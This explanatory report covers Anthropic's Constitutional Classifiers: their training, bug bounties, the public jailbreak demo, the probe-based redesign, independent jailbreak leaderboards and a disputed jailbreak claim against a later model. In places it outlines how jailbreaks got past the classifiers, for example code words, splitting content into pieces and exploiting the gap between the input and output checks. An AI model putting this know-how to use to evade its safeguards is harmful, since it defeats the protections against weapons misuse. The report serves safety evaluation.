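On 3 February 2025 Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safety classifiers for Claude, and invited the public to try to get past them. One team found a universal jailbreak within a week. Anthropic had already tested two other versions of the system, and the three results are easy to mix up. The universal jailbreak came from the public demo, while a private bounty had produced none. Anthropic's January 2026 retrospective mentions only one bug bounty, "in which one universal jailbreak was found".

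### How the first classifiers worked

The patching experiments of 2024 started from an example of a jailbreak. Anthropic started from a written description of what the classifiers should block, so it could train them before anyone had found a way past them. It called this description a constitution. (The document that shapes Claude's own values has the same name, but is separate.)

Anthropic published its rules for chemical weapons. The short forbidden section covers acquiring, making and weaponising the chemicals that an international treaty controls most tightly, and evading the controls on them. The allowed section is much longer and includes common medicines, school chemistry and gardening advice. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making counterfeit money, because these classifiers were meant only to block chemical weapons content and Anthropic left everything else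 to Claude's safety training.

A version of Claude trained to answer any request then wrote questions and answers for every category on the list, and another model removed any refusals. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic added harmless text from contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole collection. Including the examples from the allowed list improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that can recognize harmless chemistry can be stricter about other text without blocking too much.

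The input classifier reads the system prompt and everything the user sends. It blocks requests about forbidden subjects and attempts to set up a code with Claude that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the request.

The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer stops. Users see answers as Claude writes them, so a classifier that waited for the last word would either delay every answer or flag harmful text after the user had read it. As training went on, Anthropic therefore gradually shifted from judging the classifier on each separate estimate to judging it on its highest estimate so far.

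Because the output classifier can stop an answer partway through, Anthropic checked whether users would see anything harmful before the cutoff. It took 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut each answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2%, the user would already have seen something harmful.

To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the list, generates new examples from it and retrains the classifiers, without collecting examples by hand. The company did this during development whenever it noticed a weakness. It reduced false positives the same way, by adding wrongly blocked subjects to the allowed list. Editing the list works better for new subjects than for new ways of disguising a request, which Anthropic would probably also have to add to the rewriting step.

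### Three tests of three systems

| | Private bounty | Automated test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Ten, on chemical weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants over two months | 10,000 machine-generated prompts | 339 participants who passed at least one level, in a week |
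| Result | No universal jailbreak | Attack success rate down from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
| Effect on ordinary use | About 44% of traffic refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | No figure from Anthropic |

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic announced the private bounty on 8 August 2024, when no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic ran it by invitation through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties, and said a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions.

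About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, including professors, experienced contractors and keen newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got answered. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a Claude model with no safety training. After submitting a report, participants learned which answers had passed and could usually try once more. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. It estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417, and its announcement used the cautious figure of over 3,000.

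None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when Anthropic required only half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Nine answered more than six at that level. When Anthropic required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Many high-scoring answers also earned more points than their usefulness justified, some because they were long and others because the participant had asked a milder question than the one on the list. Anthropic concluded that participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers.

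One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Anthropic did not count this as a classifier failure, which is fair, but a real attacker would benefit whichever part had failed.

Anthropic later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. Even the model with no safety training adequately answered only about 16% of them, probably because participants had disguised their questions so heavily that the original meaning was lost. Safety training reduced this only to 14%, whereas the input classifier reduced it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

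The prototype tested in the bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which is too much for any commercial service. Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University, who took part in the bounty, said it would often refuse basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can be very hard to beat if they are allowed to block almost half of all traffic, but it is much weaker evidence about a version that people would want to use.

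Anthropic therefore built an updated version of the classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Sonnet. It also lengthened the allowed list, reset the thresholds, and used more training data. It tested this version with machine-generated prompts instead of human testers. The classifiers increased the computation needed for Claude's answers by 23.7%, because two more models had to process every conversation.

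The drop in attack success to 4.4% is impressive because the test included many prompts, and 5,681 of them used disguises that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. The classifiers could not catch these just by recognising familiar disguises. None of the disguises got answers to all ten questions. But Anthropic had also chosen the thresholds to catch as many of its test jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false positives, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Like other tests with a prepared list of attacks, this one also provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

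The small rise in refusals is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. A working chemist would have noticed the classifiers far more often than that average suggests. In a sample of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult but harmless science questions.

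### A week of public attacks

The public demo had eight levels, each with a question that participants had to use jailbreaks to get answered in detail. Anthropic described the system as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the new technique and a focus on chemical weapons, but didn't name the exact build of the classifiers. Only the updated version had that focus, so the demo probably used that version or something close to it. Anthropic left the build unchanged all week.

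On the first day, VentureBeat reported a bug in the demo's interface that let some participants, including Pliny the Liberator, advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Pliny evidently tried the demo, so later accounts that he turned the challenge down must mean that he declined to compete seriously. Because of the bug, screenshots of completed levels from that day are weak evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic does not seem to have counted such cases, since it said nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days.

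Anthropic offered no prize at first. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a user who complained that the community was doing Anthropic's work "with no reward" so that the company could make more profit. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

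On 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed every level, but without a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. That was Valen Tagliabue. By the time the demo closed the next day, three more entrants had done it:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was on the border. He had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question, and to rework the prompt considerably for some of the others.
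- Andres Aldana passed all eight levels with jailbreaks that did not count as universal.

Tagliabue and Aldana each used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the two promised prizes and added $25,000 for the two entrants who had not qualified for either, for a total of $55,000.

The usual figures for the demo (339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours) cover only people who passed at least one level. Anthropic left out the rest to better gauge how the system held up against people with some skill. In total, 13,960 users spent over 10,000 hours on the demo, in more than 800,000 chats.

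Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review on the opening day that the system wasn't bulletproof and that what mattered was how much effort a jailbreak would take. By that measure, the demo's results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Four successes in 3,700 hours is one for every 925 hours of attack, but a week has only 168 hours, so no winner can have spent nearly that long. The average includes hundreds of people who failed, and a talented attacker will be much quicker.

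It is also unclear why participants broke the demo within a week when the prototype had withstood two months of roughly similar total effort. If the demo ran the updated classifiers, they were probably less strict than the prototype. Far more people took part in the demo, and they could have each answer graded as they went, whereas bounty participants had to submit a report and usually got one retry. Anthropic changed all of this at once, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

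The grading gave participants a large advantage over real attackers, who would have to test instructions by following them, which is slow and, with nerve agents, dangerous. Claude compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards and judged whether they shared enough detail. Claude sometimes refused to grade an answer, in about 1% of cases overall and 10% for the fourth question, and most participants ran the grader again. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of all submissions were graded incorrectly, and it rechecked the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

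Anthropic had another reason to think the demo was easier to attack than a live service. On a live service, it would watch for users who kept triggering the classifiers, investigate them, and retrain the classifiers if it found a weakness. This is plausible, and the experiments on rapid patching partly support it. But real attackers can take longer than a week, and a working jailbreak could be worth more than $20,000 to them.

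### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, said on the day the demo opened that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection. He also pasted the first of the eight questions, about protective measures for someone handling a nerve agent, into DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 answered it without any jailbreak, adding only a warning at the end, which suggests that passing the first level gave little help towards making a weapon.

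Anthropic based the criterion on the attacker it expects, a non-expert who needs dozens of answers. This person can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the method has to work reliably. The answers also have to be specific instructions, since general knowledge is easy to find elsewhere. Sharma contrasted jailbreaks that "get the model to swear" with those that switch the safety mechanisms off completely.

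Anthropic supported this with a simple model. It assumed that making a weapon takes a number of steps, all of which must succeed, and that a person succeeds at a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The best participant in the private bounty got full answers to six of the ten questions, so Anthropic assumed that an attacker would have a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each step and would otherwise get a half-detailed one. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%, and the chance of completing a process of n steps is 0.77ⁿ.

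| Steps required | Chance of success with an unrestricted model | Chance of success against the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 27% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% |

In Anthropic's model of a multi-step project, the classifiers make success about 36,000 times less likely over 50 steps (Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly five orders of magnitude). They make it about three times less likely over five steps and hardly help for a single question. The model therefore supports Anthropic's position on long weapons projects and Willison's on anything short. Anthropic calls the model an illustration and acknowledges that the steps of a real project are not independent. A person who gets a bad answer can often notice the problem and ask again, which would considerably reduce the benefit over 50 steps.

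Willison objected before the results were in, and the results strengthened his objection. Tagliabue and Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak. Someone who wanted the information would not mind using several prompts instead of one. It would have taken more work, and without Anthropic's grader they might not have known when a prompt had succeeded, but they would have got the same eight answers.

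The result of the private bounty also depends on the choice of criterion. Anthropic announced that no participant had found a universal jailbreak. The announcement did not mention that nine reports contained answers to at least seven of the ten questions in half the detail, though Anthropic had paid for these partial results and the accompanying paper gives them in full. Under the looser definition in Anthropic's later safeguards report, some of the nine might have qualified as universal, depending on how much detail is required and how their answers were spread over the different kinds of weapon.

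For weapons that take dozens of steps to make, it is sensible to define the worst case as a jailbreak that gets every question answered. But this all-or-nothing standard is a poor summary of a test, because "no universal jailbreak" can describe both a system that answered none of the questions and one that answered most of them. Outsiders would learn more from the number of questions answered and how detailed the answers were.

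### What Anthropic took from the winners

Anthropic published the four general types of technique that had worked best, but not the prompts. None of the four was new, and Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales had predicted one of them in the MIT Technology Review article on the day the demo opened. The winners seem to have succeeded by patiently applying familiar ideas to this particular pair of classifiers, which fits what happened to other published defences once researchers attacked them directly.

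One kind of attack worked specifically against the output classifier, which was supposed to catch whatever the input classifier had missed but judged the answer without seeing the request. The two classifiers were trained on similar material, so an attacker who understood the gap between them could exploit it.

Anthropic also planned to improve the grader, further reduce false positives and computing costs, and combine the classifiers with other safeguards. It had already learned from the 128-token fault in the bounty to test the software around a classifier as thoroughly as the classifier itself, and the interface bug in the demo reinforced that lesson.

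The demo can't show how long a jailbreak lasts after publication. Anthropic had frozen the classifiers, so the winning prompt would have kept working until the demo closed. The company did not say how long a patch would have taken, only that it would build the findings into future versions. The second generation of classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2026, judges each answer together with the request that produced it.

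## How Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers, May 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, with classifiers developed from those in the February demo. It was the company's first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic's policy requires once a model could significantly help a non-expert make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not established whether Opus 4 was that capable and adopted the safeguards as a precaution.

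Over the next eight months, bounty participants and government testers found ways past the classifiers, and Anthropic replaced the design. Nearly all of this happened in private, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic.

### What the launch safeguards covered

At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The February demo had been about chemical weapons, so Opus 4 had to rely mainly on its safety training to refuse questions like the demo's. Even within biology, coverage was narrow. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article from launch day, Perrigo quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company was targeting only "the most pernicious" misuses, such as those that might cause a pandemic.

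Anthropic also said that the new measures were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The upgrade probably would not have affected a template for writing malware posted that week.

Anthropic warned that the live classifiers might be easier to beat than the demo's because they were smaller and meant to produce fewer false positives. Its automated tests used only known attacks. The company applied known disguises to 25 harmful biology questions to make 10,000 prompts, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful jailbreaks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the private bounty.

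Anthropic also tested its patching method on its own classifiers. It trained a classifier on variants of the older half of about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, and the attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to a real patch on Claude than the experiments on other companies' models, but it too used prompts that people had written before the patch existed.

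### The bounty and the jailbreak it produced

Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the new classifiers, which were guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a private test (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That bounty closed on 18 May, and its participants moved to a new one for Opus 4 on the day the model launched. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media that concerned biological weapons, which gave it another way to learn about published templates.

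The new rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic justified the top reward by the amount of work involved. The four entrants who passed every level of the February demo had each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. For 50 hours of work, $26,000 comes to $520 an hour, but that leaves out everyone who spends as long and finds nothing. The demo's jailbreaks also needed a lot of reworking. After answering seven questions, each entrant needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so a stranger who copied one of these jailbreaks might not have got very far.

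Perrigo reported that, on launch day, a spokesperson said the bounty programme had so far produced one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had patched, and that the finder had received $25,000. The article doesn't say when the jailbreak was reported or patched, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic's January 2026 remark about a bounty with one universal jailbreak may refer to this case rather than to the February demo.

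Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak from an expert red-teamer would help a novice. It asked 24 people with a scientific education but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Anthropic found that the jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, even though the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

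The trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, it supported Anthropic's view that jailbreaks which get past the classifiers tend to make Claude's answers much worse. That view has not held up for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on scientific benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost only 7.7% when it had plenty of time to reason. The researchers, all at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

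### What the government testers found

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes a year of testing by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The two bodies found weaknesses in the classifiers before and after deployment.

The testers had far more help than a jailbreaker on social media. Anthropic gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of Claude without safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. When a prompt was blocked, testers could use the scores to see whether rewording it brought it closer to getting through. The testers' results therefore show what a very well-informed attacker could do, and ordinary users would probably have needed much longer.

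Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses individually. It patched a flaw that let certain false statements in a conversation mislead the early classifiers, and it improved their ability to recognise requests written in code. But one universal jailbreak disguised the harmful exchange so well that Anthropic decided patching that jailbreak alone would not be enough, and it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks.

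The testers found other universal jailbreaks that broke forbidden content into harmless-looking pieces. They also built software that gradually refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the article. Government testers had therefore found several universal jailbreaks within about a year, while the spokesperson had mentioned a single one in May.

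Anthropic did not say when the testers reported each jailbreak or when it fixed each one. Some of the weaknesses were in a live service for some time, but the public never had working templates for them.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The September article doesn't describe the new structure, which was probably the design in Anthropic's January 2026 paper on Constitutional Classifiers++. That paper addresses the same kinds of attack.

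The first output classifier evaluated Claude's answer without access to the request, so it failed when the meaning depended on both. If the request set up code words, an answer that used them could look harmless by itself. A harmful question could also be scattered through a long, otherwise ordinary text, so that the input classifier did not detect it and it became recognizable only once Claude began to answer.

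These attacks made Claude's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Anthropic took the difference between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could find versions that reduced accuracy less.

The new exchange classifier checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as Claude writes it, each time with the whole conversation up to that point. Anthropic could use its existing input classifier for this without special training. However, that classifier was larger than the one previously used to check answers, so the new arrangement needed 50% more compute.

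### A cheap check before an expensive one

To use less compute, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the stronger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the stronger one. Only the stronger classifier can block an exchange, so the smaller one can be oversensitive without annoying users.

If Claude handles 1,000 exchanges and the strong classifier uses one unit of computing on each, checking everything takes 1,000 units. A first classifier that needs a third as much computing uses 333 units, and if it sends 10% of the exchanges to the strong classifier, that adds another 100. The total is 433 units, 77% of which the first classifier uses. Improving the strong classifier would hardly reduce this total, so the next reduction had to come from a first classifier that uses less computing.

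Anthropic's answer was a probe, a simple calculation on Claude's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model produces as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

In this formula, a stands for the activations, w and b for numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ for a function that turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1. Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

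| Design | First check | Strong classifier | Total for 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier reads everything | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small classifier first, 10% passed on | 333 | 100 | 433 |
| Probe first, 5.5% passed on | almost 0 | 55 | about 55 |

The units are invented, but the proportions are Anthropic's and match the eightfold saving it reports from the second design to the third.

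The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, which complicated its training. Two answers can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them become dangerous. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score the shared opening at about 50%. Anthropic therefore gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe could give the opening a low score and still react to what came later. Anthropic also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

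When the probe passes an exchange on to the strong classifier, the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. In a test on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the combination did better than either part alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. An attacker who rewrites a prompt to get past the classifier still has to get past the probe, which works from Claude's activations instead of the text. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder to manipulate.

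One drawback of this arrangement is that the strong classifier checks only the exchanges the probe flags, so it cannot catch harmful ones that the probe misses. As an invented example, if the probe flagged 98 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second stage blocked 95% of those, the system would block about 93. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Because a probe is trained on the activations of one model, Anthropic probably has to train a new one for each new version of Claude.

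### How much better the new system was

Anthropic had outside red-teamers attack each design in turn, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Live traffic refused |
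|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and fairly certain. The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier, although part of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers.

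The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the old rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. But Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

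Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions. Anthropic's technical paper uses a looser definition, under which a jailbreak is universal if it gets answers to a majority of the questions in a field. The high-risk vulnerability would seem to meet that definition.

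According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the previous design, which ran two classifiers in sequence. The bounty had produced none that got full detail on every question, so skilled attackers may find universal jailbreaks that a bounty misses.

The final system did not stop the strongest attackers either. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, while the three Claude models in the test lost less than 5% of their performance. The test used only 25 prompts, and few people who copy templates would have the resources to run the attack.

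Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, an 87% drop from the first classifiers' 0.38%. But a later version of the old design had already reduced refusals to 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 for a second check and the system flagged 50, so nearly all the exchanges that got a second check would have been answered as usual.

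### What outside testers measured

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing. According to the British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

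*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that for some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. That is 42 times as long, so it is probably the same result. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. This is consistent with developers putting their strongest safeguards on biology, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Davies also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted jailbreaks, and credited the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. Neither summary links the times to a particular company, so they may not apply to Claude.

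FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, did name the models it tested. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five fields.

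| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave summarise this as tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, neither of them Claude. The researchers had also found none in Claude Opus 4.8 when they tested it two weeks earlier.

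This is good independent evidence that Claude resists combinations of familiar techniques much better than some competitors. But the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Their automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders recognised. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of the questions would have scored about 61% and not counted as universal.

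A sample of 1,000 also covers only a tiny fraction of the more than 100 million combinations that the techniques allow. Finding no working jailbreak in 1,000 is statistically compatible with up to about 0.3% of all combinations working, or about 300,000 jailbreaks. A clean result can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol had one, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that other researchers found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

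Timm and colleagues expected developers to have already patched widely shared prompts, so they mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying the prompts word for word. Their results therefore don't show whether any published Claude template still worked in its original wording, or how long Anthropic took to block the ones that didn't.

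## The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 at its launch

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that restrict work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. About a day later Pliny the Liberator announced that he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that his post did not show a jailbreak.

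The two versions have the same weights, so only the classifiers keep the public from using the model's hacking skills. Anthropic measured those skills on a version of the Firefox browser with known flaws. Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model down. Opus 4.8 also answers requests that a classifier flags in the Claude app. The classifier for work on frontier AI models behaved differently at first, but since 11 June it has also sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

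This arrangement is more convenient than a refusal, but it makes jailbreak claims harder to judge. A detailed answer to a hacking question may mean that someone bypassed Fable 5's classifiers, or it may be the answer Opus 4.8 gives everyone.

### Tests before the launch

Before the release, Anthropic had outsiders attack the cybersecurity safeguards. It was mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, which in these tests meant one that unblocked most or all hacking tasks. Much of the testing used Opus 4.8, with nearly the same safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

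| Testers | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, partly extended to longer tasks after about two more days |
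| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | One method that exploited a Firefox flaw, others for simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs and ALICE | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No task completed |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | No harmful answers to single questions, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |

The public bounty is the basis for Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. The hours are an estimate and work out to an average of one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations on the one before. Unlike real attackers, participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The private bounty did test Fable 5, but it was short and Anthropic restricted who could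 enter.

The UK institute's result was less reassuring because its testers got answers to questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, although they could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long attack. The institute called these interim results from a compressed test. Anthropic published the results on launch day and described breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

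### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that Pliny made his claim on X less than 48 hours after the launch. He said he had combined several known kinds of trick. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and that he published several screenshots as evidence. He also posted what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, including instructions about its personality, tone and when to refuse.

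An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals does not switch them off.

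Anthropic had also examined his examples. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

The spokesperson used a narrower definition of a jailbreak than Anthropic does elsewhere. In its launch tests, the company counted two successes in the public bounty as jailbreaks, although both involved simple tasks that also have legitimate uses. Anthropic also lists safety training among Fable 5's safeguards. If Pliny got answers that this training should have prevented, he jailbroke the model in the ordinary sense, even if he never got past a classifier.

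### Whether the classifiers should have stopped these answers

None of Fable 5's new classifiers covered psychological manipulation, so an answer on that subject shows at most that the safety training failed. It is less clear whether they covered explosives, because the launch documents don't list explosives as a separate field, but a classifier might treat some questions about them as chemistry.

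Anthropic's argument is weakest on chemistry. The launch classifiers were broad, and Anthropic later wrote that it had made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. If Fable 5 itself answered a chemistry question in detail, a classifier may well have missed something it was set to catch, even if the answer is in textbooks. Such a miss would be harmless because the information was public, but it would still be a failure, and a minor jailbreak under Anthropic's later classification.

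Whether the cybersecurity outputs are evidence of a jailbreak depends on what Pliny asked for. According to a detailed list Anthropic published in July, the classifiers should block malware, exploit development and help with avoiding detection, but not general descriptions of attacks or security practices taught in schools. An explanation of how ransomware works would therefore be no evidence of a jailbreak, but working ransomware would be strong evidence. The list describes the classifiers after Fable 5's return, and the launch version may have differed somewhat. The news reports give only the subjects of the screenshots, which is too little to tell whether Pliny got a general explanation or working code.

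Even a screenshot of Fable 5 starting on an exploit would not prove much, because the model can work on one for some time before a classifier interrupts it. In one of Anthropic's tests, with no attempt to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 exploit-writing sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to show the finished exploit.

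### Which model wrote them

Anthropic's statement that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 is plausible. The fallback sends questions on these subjects to Opus 4.8, and Infobae reports that Pliny's own set-up included a modified version of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is much easier to misuse than Fable 5. In Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, but 5% with Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 wrote an answer after a fallback, then Fable 5's classifier had worked.

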